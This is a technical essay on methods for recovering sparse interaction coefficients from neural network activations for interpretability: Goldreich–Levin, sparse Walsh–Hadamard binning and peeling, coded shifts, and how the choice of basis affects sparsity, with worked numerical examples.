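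It isn't obvious which of these bounds applies to a neural network. A forward pass normally gives the same activation each time, but there is noise if the researcher samples the model's output at random or fills masked positions with random words. A more common complication is that the surrogate leaves out many small coefficients. Under random probes they look much like noise, but repeating a probe doesn't average them away, and they leave some error that additional probes can't remove. The bounds for exactly sparse functions don't cover this case, so I would treat them as optimistic for real networks.

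### Few probes can still mean too much computation

These results concern the number of probes, and none of them shortens the list of candidates. For 100 variables and degree at most 5, the matrix has about 79 million columns, one for each candidate. With 2,000 probes it has 1.6 × 10¹¹ entries, or 20 gigabytes at one bit each. A lasso solver has to go through the matrix many times, which is demanding but possible. For 1,000 variables, the list grows to 8.3 trillion candidates. The number of probes rises only modestly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, but a matrix with 3,000 probes would take up about 3 petabytes.

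*One-Shot Neural Architecture Search via Compressive Sensing* (2019) limits the degree to $d$ for this reason, which reduces the number of candidates from $2^n$ to the order of $n^d$. It also mentions alternatives to ℓ1 minimisation, such as orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one basis function at a time and refits after each addition. The standard form of orthogonal matching pursuit still compares every candidate with the readings at each step.

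Finding a parity function can be computationally difficult even when it requires few random probes. If the readings are exact, each one gives a linear equation modulo 2 in the unknown set of variables, and Gaussian elimination usually recovers the set from slightly more than $n$ random probes. If a small fraction of the readings have the wrong sign, a number of probes proportional to $n$ still contains enough information to identify the set, but elimination spreads the errors through the equations, and no known algorithm finds the set in time polynomial in $n$. A researcher who can choose the inputs can avoid this difficulty by using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm or coded probes, which search for large coefficients without listing all the candidates.

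## Choosing the probes to find a sparse set of interactions

A researcher who chooses the inputs can find the large parity coefficients without going through a list of candidates. The simplest case, where random probes fail, is a single unknown parity function $\chi_S$ whose readings sometimes have the wrong sign. Suppose there are 100 variables and each reading is independently wrong with probability 10%.

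We can test whether x₁ belongs to $S$ by probing a random input, then flipping x₁ and probing again. Without errors, the two readings have opposite signs if x₁ is in $S$ and the same sign otherwise. The comparison gives the right answer when both readings are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time. A majority vote over 45 random inputs fails with a probability below 1 in 10,000. All 100 variables can share the first reading of each pair, so 45 × 101 = 4,545 probes identify $S$ with a probability of at least 99%, and the only computation is counting votes.

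Random inputs don't supply such pairs, because two random settings of 100 variables almost never differ in exactly one. The algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, from *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, instead adds random inputs together modulo 2 until only one non-zero bit remains. Each addition amplifies the noise, and the algorithm takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ random probes and as much time. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) still describes it as the state of the art, together with a variant by Lyubashevsky that needs only slightly more than $n$ probes but even more time. As *On the Hardness of PAC-learning Stabilizer States with Noise* (2021) explains, researchers widely believe the problem is hard even for quantum computers, and cryptographers rely on that belief. Nobody has proved that a fast algorithm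 is impossible.

When $S$ is known to be small, the researcher can test every candidate subset. For example, there are about 79 million subsets of up to five out of 100 variables. Testing them all becomes impractical as the limit on the size of $S$ grows, and *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) calls finding a polynomial-time algorithm for that case a wide-open challenge.

Comparing pairs works as long as one parity function dominates. If the readings are ±1 and agree with $\chi_S$ on more than three quarters of all inputs, the vote is correct regardless of which inputs they disagree on. But a coefficient of 0.3 corresponds to only 65% agreement, and a neuron can have several coefficients of that size. The vote on x₁ then reflects the combined weight of all the subsets that contain x₁, without showing how much each subset contributes.

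### Splitting the subsets into groups

The Goldreich–Levin algorithm separates them. Goldreich and Levin published it in 1989 as a tool for cryptography, and Kushilevitz and Mansour developed a version for learning theory in 1991. Given a threshold τ, the algorithm returns a list that, with high probability, contains every subset whose coefficient has absolute value at least τ and no subset whose coefficient has absolute value below τ/2.

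It begins with all $2^n$ subsets in one group and takes the variables in order:

1. Split each group in two, according to whether a subset contains the next variable.
2. Estimate the weight of each new group, meaning the sum of the squared coefficients of its subsets.
3. Discard every group whose estimated weight is at most τ²/2.
4. Repeat with the next variable until each remaining group holds a single subset.

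A group that contains a coefficient of τ or more weighs at least τ², so it stays.

The difficult step is the second, since a group can contain far too many subsets to add up one at a time. After $k$ splits, a group consists of all subsets that contain exactly the variables $S$ among the first $k$ and any selection of the others. Write an input as $(y, z)$, where $y$ holds the first $k$ variables and $z$ the rest. The weight of the group is

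$$\sum_T \hat f(S \cup T)^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[f(y,z)\,\chi_S(y)\; f(y',z)\,\chi_S(y')\big],$$

where $T$ runs over the subsets of the remaining variables, and $y$, $y'$ and $z$ are independent and uniformly random. Each sample therefore takes two probes, on inputs that share their last $n-k$ variables.

Rubinfeld and Peng (2026), in *Lecture 18*, a set of course notes from MIT, derive this in two steps. First fix $z$ and average $f(y,z)\chi_S(y)$ over $y$. Every term whose part among the first $k$ variables differs from $S$ cancels, which leaves

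$$g(z) = \sum_T \hat f(S\cup T)\,\chi_T(z).$$

By Parseval's identity, the mean of $g(z)^2$ is the weight of the group. The product of two readings with the same $z$ and independent $y$ and $y'$ has mean $g(z)^2$. Squaring a single reading wouldn't estimate the weight, because for a function with values ±1 the square is always 1.

Parseval's identity also limits the number of groups that survive each stage. If every weight estimate is accurate to within τ²/4, each surviving group has a weight of at least τ²/4. Groups at the same stage have no subsets in common, so for a target function between −1 and +1 their weights add up to at most 1. At most 4/τ² groups can therefore survive a stage, regardless of the number of variables. Each of them splits in two, so the algorithm makes at most 8*n*/τ² weight estimates in total. For 100 variables and τ = 0.3, at most 44 groups survive each stage and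 the algorithm makes at most about 8,900 estimates, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients.

### The AND neuron with idle variables

If we add eighteen variables that the neuron ignores to the one that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), its four non-zero coefficients are still 1/4 each, so its total weight is 1/4. With τ = 0.2, the algorithm discards groups that weigh 0.02 or less.

The first split separates the subsets that contain x₁ from those that don't. To estimate the first group's weight, the researcher draws pairs of inputs that share x₂ to x₂₀ but have independent values of x₁, then multiplies the two readings by the two values of x₁. The product is 1 when x₂ and both values of x₁ are +1, and 0 otherwise. This happens for one pair in eight, so the average product is 1/8, which matches the group's weight of 2 × (1/4)². The other group also has weight 1/8, and the search keeps both.

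Splitting on x₂ gives four groups, each with one non-zero coefficient and a weight of 1/16. Splitting on the idle variable x₃ then gives eight groups. In the four that contain x₃, the extra factor $x_3 x_3'$ is −1 as often as +1, so the estimated weights are close to zero and the algorithm discards those groups. The same happens for each of the remaining idle variables. After 150 weight estimates, the algorithm returns four of the 1,048,576 subsets: the empty set, {x₁}, {x₂} and {x₁, x₂}.

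The order of the variables affects the number of estimates needed but not the result. If the eighteen idle variables come first, only one group survives each of the first eighteen splits, and the total is 42 estimates.

The coefficients of the AND of thirty variables are all far below any practical threshold, so the algorithm would discard both groups at the first split and correctly return an empty list.

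### How many probes Goldreich–Levin takes

Each product lies between −1 and +1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, $32\ln(2/\delta)/\tau^4$ pairs are enough for one estimate with failure probability δ. All the groups at one stage can share the same pairs and forward passes, because the researcher uses $S$ only when multiplying the readings by $\chi_S(y)\chi_S(y')$.

For 100 variables, τ = 0.3 and a 10% chance that at least one estimate is too inaccurate, Goldreich–Levin needs about 96,000 probes per stage and 9.6 million in total, which takes under three hours at 1,000 forward passes a second. With τ = 0.1, it needs 915 million probes, which takes nearly eleven days at the same rate. Goldreich–Levin uses more forward passes than random sampling to reduce other computation, which is a poor tradeoff for a large language model when the candidates are few enough to list.

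The number of queries depends much less on the number of variables, n, than on the threshold, τ. *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) gives a version of Goldreich–Levin that makes on the order of $n\log(n/\delta)$ queries, multiplied by a polynomial in 1/τ. *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) states the theorem for any function with absolute value at most 1, so it covers rescaled activations as well as yes/no outputs. Reing and colleagues build on Goldreich–Levin to search for groups of neurons that matter jointly.

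The algorithm also has no limit on degree. O'Donnell contrasts it with the low-degree algorithm, which uses random examples to estimate all coefficients up to some degree and requires nearly all of the function's weight to be on low-degree terms. Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm requires the weight to be concentrated on a small collection of subsets of any size, but it has to choose the inputs. It works well for functions whose coefficients have a small sum of absolute values, such as decision trees with outputs of ±1, for which the sum is at most the number of leaves.

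### Adding coefficients together in bins

The Walsh–Hadamard transform turns a full table of 2ⁿ readings into 2ⁿ parity coefficients. In *Nearly Optimal Deterministic Algorithm for Sparse Walsh-Hadamard Transform*, Cheraghchi and Indyk (2015) trace a large body of research on its sparse versions back to Goldreich and Levin. They write that most of the recent versions map the coefficients into a small number of bins. If the function is sparse, most large coefficients land in a bin of their own, where the algorithm can locate and measure them.

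The mapping comes from probing a small part of the input set. Suppose we hold all but three variables at +1 and probe the eight settings of x₁, x₂ and x₃. On these inputs the parity functions x₁x₇ and x₁x₁₂x₁₅ both equal x₁, so their coefficients are indistinguishable. The transform of the eight readings gives one number for each subset of {x₁, x₂, x₃}, which is the sum of the coefficients of all parity functions that include exactly those variables among the three. With 20 variables, each sum has 131,072 coefficients. Engineers call this aliasing and usually try to avoid it.

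The eight inputs form a linear subspace, so combining the flips of any two gives another input in the set. In general, the researcher picks $b$ patterns of variables to flip and probes all $2^b$ combinations of them. A subset's bin depends on whether the subset contains an odd or even number of variables from each pattern.

Patterns of one variable each are easy to follow but separate low-degree interactions poorly. If the patterns are x₁, x₂ and x₃, then 136 of the 190 pairs among 20 variables contain none of the three, so they all fall into the same bin. With three random patterns, any two subsets share a bin with probability 1/8.

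To find which of a bin's 131,072 subsets is responsible for its value, the researcher flips a variable, say x₇, in all eight probes and repeats the transform. This reverses the sign of every coefficient whose subset contains x₇ and leaves the others unchanged. If a bin holds a single large coefficient, its value keeps the same magnitude under every flip, and the subset consists of the variables whose flips reverse its sign. If a bin holds two large coefficients, flipping a variable that belongs to only one of their subsets changes the magnitude, which reveals the collision.

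The researcher probes each subspace with one unshifted set of eight inputs and one shifted set for each of the 20 variables, which makes 21 sets, or 168 probes. When x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the free variables, shifting any of them only reorders the same eight inputs, so the researcher can skip those three sets, or 24 probes.

### A worked example with twenty variables

Suppose the target function, unknown to the researcher, is

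$$f(x) = 0.5\,x_1x_4x_{10} \;-\; 0.3\,x_2x_4x_{17} \;+\; 0.2\,x_2x_5.$$

The first subspace varies x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the second varies x₄, x₅ and x₆. In each case the remaining 17 variables start at +1. Only two of the eight bins in each subspace are ever non-zero:

| Variable flipped | Subspace 1, bin {x₁} | Subspace 1, bin {x₂} | Subspace 2, bin {x₅} | Subspace 2, bin {x₄} | Bin {x₄} after subtraction |
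|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| x₁ | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| x₄ | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| x₅ | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| x₁₀ | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| x₁₇ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| any other | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

In the first subspace, bin {x₁} always has magnitude 0.5, and its sign reverses for x₁, x₄ and x₁₀, so it gives the term 0.5 x₁x₄x₁₀. The magnitude of bin {x₂} varies between 0.1 and 0.5, so it contains a collision. In the second subspace, bin {x₅} gives the term 0.2 x₂x₅ in the same way, and bin {x₄} contains another collision.

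The third term, −0.3 x₂x₄x₁₇, shares its bin with another term in both subspaces. But the researcher already knows that x₁x₄x₁₀ falls into bin {x₄} of the second subspace, and what it contributes under each shift. Subtracting that contribution gives the last column, where the magnitude is constant at 0.3 and the sign reverses for x₂, x₄ and x₁₇. In this step, called peeling, the algorithm subtracts each coefficient it identifies from all the other bins that coefficient falls into, which can leave other coefficients alone in their bins. Subtracting the second and third terms from bin {x₂} of the first subspace leaves zero in every row, which confirms the result.

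The two subspaces took 336 probes, compared with 1,048,576 possible inputs. Peeling would have stopped early if two of the terms had shared a bin in both subspaces. With eight bins per subspace and random patterns, the probability of this for a given pair is 1/64, and a third subspace would lower it to 1/512.

The test for a lone coefficient can also go wrong when several coefficients have the same size, which neural networks can easily produce. Consider an AND neuron with outputs of ±1:

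$$-\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_1x_2.$$

In a subspace that varies neither x₁ nor x₂, all four terms fall into one bin. The bin's value is 1, and flipping either x₁ or x₂ alone changes it to −1. These values match a single parity, x₁x₂, with coefficient 1. A shift that flips both variables reveals the mistake, because the neuron gives −1 where the parity would give +1. A few additional random shifts are therefore worth the extra evaluations.

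### SPRIGHT and noisy readings

In *SPRIGHT*, Li, Bradley and colleagues (2015) worked out how many bins peeling needs and adapted the method to noisy readings. Peeling comes from error-correcting codes, where a decoder recovers lost symbols by repeatedly solving the equations that contain only one unknown. Li and colleagues proved that three subspaces with about 0.41 bins each per non-zero coefficient are enough if the number of coefficients $K$ is at most about the cube root of the number of inputs. With so few bins, most coefficients share a bin with others, and many can be recovered only after peeling removes those others. Denser functions need six to eight subspaces.

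Without noise, the method uses on the order of $Kn$ probes and $Kn^2$ operations, and it does not enumerate the candidate subsets.

Noise can reverse the sign of a bin and so put a wrong variable into the subset. One version of SPRIGHT handles this by applying the comparison from the start of this section to bins instead of single readings. For each variable, it repeats a set of random shifts with that variable also flipped, then decides by majority vote whether the variable belongs to the subset. This takes about $n^2$ shifts. A second version takes its shifts from an error-correcting code and needs only on the order of $n$, as in the noiseless case.

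The second version has a weakness when applied to a neural network. It determines the sign of each coefficient by repeating the unshifted probes many times and taking a vote, which only helps if the noise differs between repetitions. A deterministic forward pass gives the same reading every time, including the same error from thousands of small coefficients. The first version compares readings at different random shifts, so the small coefficients combine differently each time.

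The proofs also assume that the non-zero coefficients belong to subsets drawn uniformly at random from all 2ⁿ. Such subsets contain about half the variables, whereas the interactions that interest interpretability researchers usually contain only a few and often overlap. Li and colleagues say that their analysis extends to other distributions.

Cheraghchi and Indyk avoid this assumption. Their algorithm fixes all its probes in advance, uses no randomness and works for every function. The total error in its estimated coefficients is at most a constant times the sum of the absolute values of all but the $k$ largest coefficients. For any fixed positive α, the algorithm's running time is $k^{1+\alpha}$ times a power of $n$ whose exponent is at least 2/α. For α = 0.1 and $n$ = 100, that power of $n$ is at least 10⁴⁰, more than the 10³⁰ inputs in the whole set. They also give a randomised version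 that reduces this factor to the order of $n^3 \log n$.

### Spelling out a subset with fewer shifts

Using one shift per variable is wasteful if the researcher expects only low-degree interactions. Each shift shows whether a lone coefficient's sign reverses, which is one bit of information. With 1,000 variables, there are about 2⁴³ subsets of up to five variables, so in principle 43 well-chosen bits could identify any of them, whereas the simple method uses 1,000.

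A shift can flip several variables at once, and the sign then reverses if the subset contains an odd number of them. For example, if there are seven variables and the subset has at most one member, three shifts are enough to identify it, instead of seven. With the variables numbered in binary from 001 to 111, the first shift flips all variables whose last digit is 1, the second those whose middle digit is 1, and the third those whose first digit is 1. If the sign reverses under the first and third shifts but not the second, the subset contains variable 101, which is variable 5.

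This scheme fails for pairs. Variables 1 and 4 together produce the same pattern as variable 5 alone, because 001 and 100 add up to 101. BCH codes, a classical family of error-correcting codes, supply further shifts that give every subset of up to $t$ variables a different pattern. A decoder ordinarily uses the pattern of failed checks to find the few wrong bits in a long message, and here it finds the unknown subset instead. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses about $t\log_2 n$ shifts from such a code to search for interactions in prompts, and decodes the signs with the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, a standard procedure that doesn't search through the subsets.

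If the code can correct $t$ errors and the subset has $d$ members, then in a suitable arrangement decoding still recovers the right subset when noise flips up to $t - d$ signs. A researcher who expects interactions of up to three variables might choose $t = 5$ to tolerate at least two wrong signs.

Using fewer shifts saves only a few probes for 20 variables. For 1,000 variables and about 1,000 non-zero coefficients, Li and colleagues' figures suggest three subspaces of 512 bins. That requires 1.54 million probes with one shift per variable, but only about 78,000 with $t = 5$ and about 50 shifts.

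### Variables with more than two values

Some choices have more than two options, such as which of several words to put in a position. Each position in a DNA sequence has one of four bases, and each position in a protein has one of 20 amino acids. *Efficiently Computing Sparse Fourier Transforms of q-ary Functions* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2023) extends the binning method to variables with $q$ values.

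The usual workaround is one-hot encoding, which replaces each position with $q$ on/off variables, exactly one of which is on. Most settings of these variables correspond to no sequence. The all-zero setting, for example, has no letter in any position. A random sampler can avoid such settings, but the binning method has to probe entire subspaces, which contain many of them. Writing each letter as a binary number has the same problem unless $q$ is a power of 2. Encoding 20 amino acids takes five bits, which leaves 12 of the 32 codes with no matching amino acid.

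Erginbas and colleagues instead number the options from 0 to $q-1$ and work modulo $q$. The basis functions are products of waves, one for each position involved, and a shift adds 1 to the value at one position. This rotates a coefficient in the complex plane by a multiple of $1/q$ of a turn, whereas in the two-valued case a shift either flips its sign or leaves it unchanged. The angle gives the wave's frequency at that position. With four options, a quarter turn means frequency 1 and a half turn means frequency 2. Bins, collisions and peeling work as before, except that a subspace has $q^b$ inputs.

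Without noise, recovering $S$ non-zero coefficients takes on the order of $Sn$ probes. For prime $q$ and degree at most $t$, some set of $2t\lceil\log_q n\rceil$ shifts suffices. With $n = 100$ positions, $q = 5$ options and interactions of up to $t = 3$ positions, this gives 18 shifts instead of 100. In simulations the algorithm was much more efficient than the lasso, and it also performed well on RNA data, which needn't satisfy the sparsity assumption exactly.

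However, sparsity is harder to achieve when each position has more options. An interaction between two on/off variables has one coefficient, but an arbitrary interaction between two positions with 20 options each can have 19² = 361. The number of non-zero coefficients can also depend on how the researcher numbers the options, and words have no natural cyclic order to guide that numbering.

### Inputs that the algorithm dictates

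All of these methods require the network's activations on inputs that the researcher can't select for realism. Goldreich–Levin needs pairs of inputs that have the same values for some variables and random values for the rest. The binning methods need every input in each subspace. Each bin combines all the readings in a set, so a single missing reading makes every bin in that set uncertain. Records of a network's activations on ordinary text are useful only if they include the required combinations.

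With random patterns, a typical probe flips about half of the variables. If the variables stand for 100 words that the researcher keeps or masks, more than 99% of all combinations keep between 35 and 65 words. The training data of a language model trained on complete sentences may contain no such text. Uniform random probes have the same drawback, but with them the researcher can mask fewer words and adjust the basis to match, or leave out combinations that make no sense. By contrast, the cancellations behind bins and shifts depend on probing the full subspace.

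The design also has to match the number of large coefficients, which the researcher doesn't know in advance. If there are too many for the bins, few coefficients end up alone in a bin and peeling stops early. Kang, Butler and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when there is no underlying sparse structure.

How realistic the inputs are affects how sparse the coefficients are, because the coefficients describe the network's behaviour on the dictated inputs. For example, a neuron might follow x₁ closely on every text with at most a few words missing, but respond erratically when half are missing. One term would describe the neuron almost perfectly on ordinary text, but over the full set of combinations its weight could be spread across thousands of coefficients, and then neither Goldreich–Levin nor peeling would find the simple rule.

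## What happens when the assumed basis is wrong

The lasso, Goldreich–Levin and the binning methods all search for a few large coefficients in a basis the researcher has chosen. In a poorly chosen basis, even a simple function can have too many non-zero coefficients to recover. The two-input AND neuron had four non-zero parity coefficients and one AND coefficient, and the ratio doubles with each additional input.

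### The same function in three bases

An AND of $k$ inputs is a product of $k$ factors $(1+x_i)/2$. Multiplying them out gives

$$\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1+x_i}{2} = \frac{1}{2^k}\sum_{S}\chi_S(x),$$

so the function has $2^k$ parity coefficients, each equal to $2^{-k}$. In the AND basis it has one coefficient, equal to 1.

To convert in the other direction, write each ±1 variable as $x_i = 2b_i - 1$, where $b_i$ is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". A parity of $k$ inputs becomes

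$$\prod_{i=1}^{k}(2b_i-1) = \sum_{S}(-1)^{k-|S|}\,2^{|S|}\prod_{i\in S}b_i.$$

Written in terms of ANDs, the ±1 parity of two inputs is $1 - 2b_1 - 2b_2 + 4b_1b_2$. With $k$ inputs there are $2^k$ AND coefficients, and the largest has size $2^k$. The terms have to cancel almost perfectly to leave an output of ±1. With ten inputs all on, the absolute values of the terms add up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049. If each coefficient had an independent error of 1%, the sum would typically be off by about 31.

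OR is a third case. It is 0 only when every input is off, so it equals $1 - \prod(1-b_i)$. That has almost as many AND coefficients as a parity does, but a researcher who swaps the labels "on" and "off" needs only two:

| Function of ten inputs | Parity basis | AND basis | AND basis, on and off swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1,024 coefficients, each 1/1,024 | 1 | 1,024, each ±1 |
| OR | 1,024, all but the constant ±1/1,024 | 1,023, each ±1 | 2 |
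| Parity | 1 | 1,024, up to 1,024 in size | 1,024, up to 1,024 in size |

The cyclic Fourier basis fits functions of an integer that wraps around. Take cos(2π*a*/8) for *a* from 0 to 7, which uses a single frequency. Now write *a* in binary, and let $x_4$, $x_2$ and $x_1$ stand for the bits worth 4, 2 and 1, with +1 for a bit of 0 and −1 for a bit of 1. The same function is

$$0.25\,x_4 + 0.604\,x_4x_2 + 0.25\,x_4x_1 - 0.104\,x_4x_2x_1.$$

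Every term contains $x_4$, because adding 4 to *a* flips that bit and reverses the sign of the cosine. With $n$ bits, the same argument rules out half of the parity functions, and the other half all have non-zero coefficients.

Whether the non-zero coefficients are negligible depends on the frequency. With ten bits, the slowest cosine, cos(2π*a*/1024), is close to sparse in the parity basis, because the product of the top two bits accounts for 81% of its variance. For cos(2π·341*a*/1024), no parity function accounts for more than about 8% of the variance. With 20 bits and a frequency again about a third of the maximum, the largest share falls below 0.5%. Each of these cosines is a single frequency in the cyclic basis.

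### What recovery returns when the function isn't sparse

For the AND of ten inputs, even the best surrogate with a constant and 50 parity terms captures only 50/1,023 of the variance, or about 5%, by Parseval's identity. A method that discards coefficient estimates below 0.1 returns nothing. Predicting a constant still gives a mean squared error of only about 0.001, because the function is almost always 0. Faithfulness (R²) is one minus the error divided by the variance, so it is correctly zero for a constant prediction.

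Recovery can also return terms that aren't in the target function. Suppose the target is a parity of ten out of 100 variables, and the researcher considers only the 79 million parity functions of degree at most 5, whose true coefficients are all zero. With 2,000 random probes, about 600 of the estimated coefficients will exceed 0.1 in absolute value by chance, and the largest will be about 0.13. Least squares doesn't expose the problem, because there are more than enough candidates to fit all 2,000 readings exactly.

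Fresh probes do reveal the problem, because a surrogate built from those 600 estimates would have an R² of about −7 on new inputs, far worse than predicting the mean. *SPEX* (Kang and colleagues) measures faithfulness on 10,000 random masks for each text, and *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000. These test probes must not be used in the fit, and a researcher who tries several bases needs another set to evaluate the best one.

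Butler and colleagues point out that in the parity basis, high faithfulness also implies accurate coefficients, because the basis is orthonormal. By Parseval's identity, if the target has variance 1 and R² is 0.9, the squared errors of all the coefficients add up to at most 0.1, so none is off by more than 0.32. The AND basis provides no such guarantee. A ten-variable AND coefficient could be wrong by 10 and R² would still be 0.90, because the error affects only one input in 1,024.

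A held-out test can also miss rare inputs. If a neuron computes the AND of ten inputs, there is a 38% chance that it never fires on 1,000 uniformly sampled test inputs. Its measured activations then have zero variance, so R² is undefined. In a larger model, the neuron might contribute only a small part of the output, and a surrogate that ignored it would pass the test.

An expansion can fit a network's activations with a high R² even if the network does not compute in the chosen basis. For example, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) never multiplies its inputs, but its exact parity expansion includes the product x₁x₂. Researchers have proposed competing explanations of how networks trained on group operations work, even though they could test every input.

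### Low degree as a reason to expect sparsity

Researchers expect sparsity partly because of a bias in training. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) cites experiments in which networks trained on only some of the inputs filled in the rest with low-degree functions, and others in which transformers tended to learn functions that depend weakly on most input bits.

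Low degree limits the number of candidate terms, but a low-degree function can still have many terms of equal size. The mean of 1,000 inputs has degree 1 but 1,000 equal coefficients. A majority vote among an odd number of inputs has a non-zero coefficient for every subset of odd size.

Symmetry, another kind of structure, can help in such cases. The majority function treats all its inputs alike, so subsets of the same size have the same coefficient. With 16 inputs, the 65,536 coefficients therefore take at most 17 values. *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (Pavlov, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports that using this symmetry raised the accuracy of a recovered 16-input majority function from 72% to 86%.

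A function's degree also depends on the basis used to define it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an architecture induces its own basis, and call a change of basis compatible if it preserves the degree of every parity function. They prove that a learner that minimises degree in a compatible basis recovers the variables underlying its data, up to order and sign. In some incompatible bases, it instead recovers complicated mixtures of those variables.

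In small proof-of-concept experiments, ReLU networks trained on polynomials fitted the training range well but extrapolated poorly, because the functions that are simple to build from ReLUs are not polynomials. Replacing half of the ReLUs in each layer with the identity or the square function greatly improved extrapolation. The theorem assumes that training minimises degree exactly, but I still take the warning seriously, since a network can be biased towards simple functions without being biased towards functions that are simple in the parity basis.

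### Limits on how sensitive a transformer can be

Hahn and Rofin offer a reason for the low-degree bias in transformers. They define the average sensitivity of a function $f$ of $n$ inputs as

$$as_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x \frac14\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x)-f(x^{\oplus i})\big)^2,$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the input $x$ with variable $i$ flipped. For outputs of ±1 this is the average number of single flips that change the output. Expanding $f$ in parity functions turns it into $\sum_S |S|\,\hat f(S)^2$, so a function is sensitive to the extent that its weight lies on large subsets. A parity of all $n$ bits has average sensitivity $n$, majority has about $\sqrt n$, and the first bit alone has 1.

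Their main theorem links sensitivity to how fragile the network's parameters are. If a transformer's output stays between −1 and +1 and its width exceeds twelve times its number of layers, a small random change to its parameters changes its output on sufficiently long inputs by a mean square of at least about $as_n/2n$, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the width. For full parity, the bound stays near one half however small the parameter change is. Transformers that compute parity on long inputs exist, but they are therefore isolated points in parameter space, and gradient descent is unlikely to find them.

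The theorem concerns the transformer's output in the limit of long, uniformly random bit strings, so it does not rule out sensitive neurons inside the network. The effect disappears when the model can write out intermediate steps on a scratchpad. Transformers can easily learn parities of a few bits, whichever bits they involve.

The theorem is a weak argument for sparsity. When sensitivity grows more slowly than $n$, the bound tends to zero and excludes nothing. Majority is one such function, and transformers learn it well enough to handle longer inputs than they saw in training, even though it has exponentially many coefficients. The theorem does support a search that ignores interactions among a large fraction of all the inputs at once.

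### Proofs of sparse AND interactions

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, argue for sparsity in the AND basis directly. They start from a classifier's confidence in the correct answer and mask parts of one input. The coefficient of a subset $S$ is an alternating sum over its own subsets,

$$I(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,u(T),$$

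where $u(T)$ is the confidence with only the variables in $T$ unmasked, minus the confidence with everything masked. Their proof has three conditions:

- No interaction involves more than $M$ variables.
- Average confidence never falls as the number of unmasked variables rises.
- Confidence doesn't collapse under masking. If $m$ unmasked variables give some average confidence, then $m'$ of them give at least $(m'/m)^p$ times as much.

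Under these conditions, the number of interactions of a given degree with size at least τ is at most on the order of $n^{p+\delta}/(\tau|\eta|)$, where δ is a correction term and η is the share of the interactions' total size that remains after positive and negative effects cancel.

Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, using 1,000 sentences and ten words from each. Average confidence rose steadily with the number of unmasked words in 84.5% to 89.9% of cases, and $p$ was around 0.9 to 1.5. On average, about 30 to 50 of the 1,024 interactions exceeded 5% of the largest, while the theoretical limit averaged between 184 and 293. Sentences that broke the second condition had somewhat more such interactions, averaging 43 to 80, but these were still sparse.

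I find the measured counts more persuasive than the proof. Calculating η requires already knowing the interactions whose number the theorem is supposed to limit, and the limit becomes very loose when positive and negative effects nearly cancel. The theorem also limits only the number of large coefficients, not the total effect of the small ones. In the AND basis, all coefficients add up when every word is present, so 970 coefficients just below the 5% threshold could sum to about 48 times the largest one. Ren and colleagues report that this doesn't happen in their data, where most of the small coefficients are close to zero.

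The second condition is the hardest to accept when interpreting neurons. A classifier's confidence should increase as it receives more of the input, but a neuron has no correct answer to be confident in. It might activate when a word is missing, or when either of two words is present but not both.

Ren and colleagues list cases where AND interactions are not sparse, including random noise in the output, periodic functions, an OR of many variables, and tasks such as judging whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They consider tasks like the odd-ones example not typical of classification. For the OR, they suggest treating the whole group of variables as a single concept, such as "sky" for a set of blue image patches, which amounts to changing the variables.

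### Noise in the AND basis

In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues adapt binning to the AND basis. The probes again add coefficients together in bins, but to identify a lone coefficient, the researcher switches off a group of variables instead of flipping them. This sets every AND function that contains any of those variables to zero. If a bin holds one coefficient, its value stays the same when the coefficient's subset includes none of the group and becomes zero when it includes at least one member. Any other change means that several coefficients have collided in the bin.

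This is group testing, which Dorfman proposed for screening soldiers for syphilis. A laboratory mixes many blood samples and tests the mixture, which is positive if any of the samples is. Kang and colleagues need on the order of $Kt\log n$ probes for $K$ non-zero coefficients of degree at most $t$. They assume that the subsets are drawn at random and that $t$ grows more slowly than about $n^{0.41}$. They acknowledge that real interactions are often correlated, since words that matter in pairs also tend to appear in important triples.

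The method depends on exact readings. Each AND coefficient is a sum of $2^{|S|}$ readings with alternating signs, so if the readings have independent errors, the coefficient's error has $2^{|S|}$ times the variance of a single reading's error. A parity coefficient is an average over all the readings, so its error has a smaller variance than a single reading's.

Suppose a neuron copies the first of ten on/off variables, and the researcher measures all 1,024 combinations with an independent error of 0.01 each. In the AND basis, the true coefficient of 1 has a typical error of about 0.014. The coefficient for all ten variables should be 0 but has a typical error of 0.32, which looks like a ten-way interaction a third as strong as the real effect. In the parity basis, every coefficient has a typical error of about 0.0003.

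Kang and colleagues prove a version of their result with noise, but they add noise of equal variance to each bin after the transform. Noise in the forward passes would affect the bins unequally. In a group of 256 readings, one bin depends on a single reading and another on all 256, so the second has 16 times the error of the first. The proof also assumes that all non-zero coefficients have the same magnitude, although the researchers expect a lower limit on magnitude to be enough in practice.

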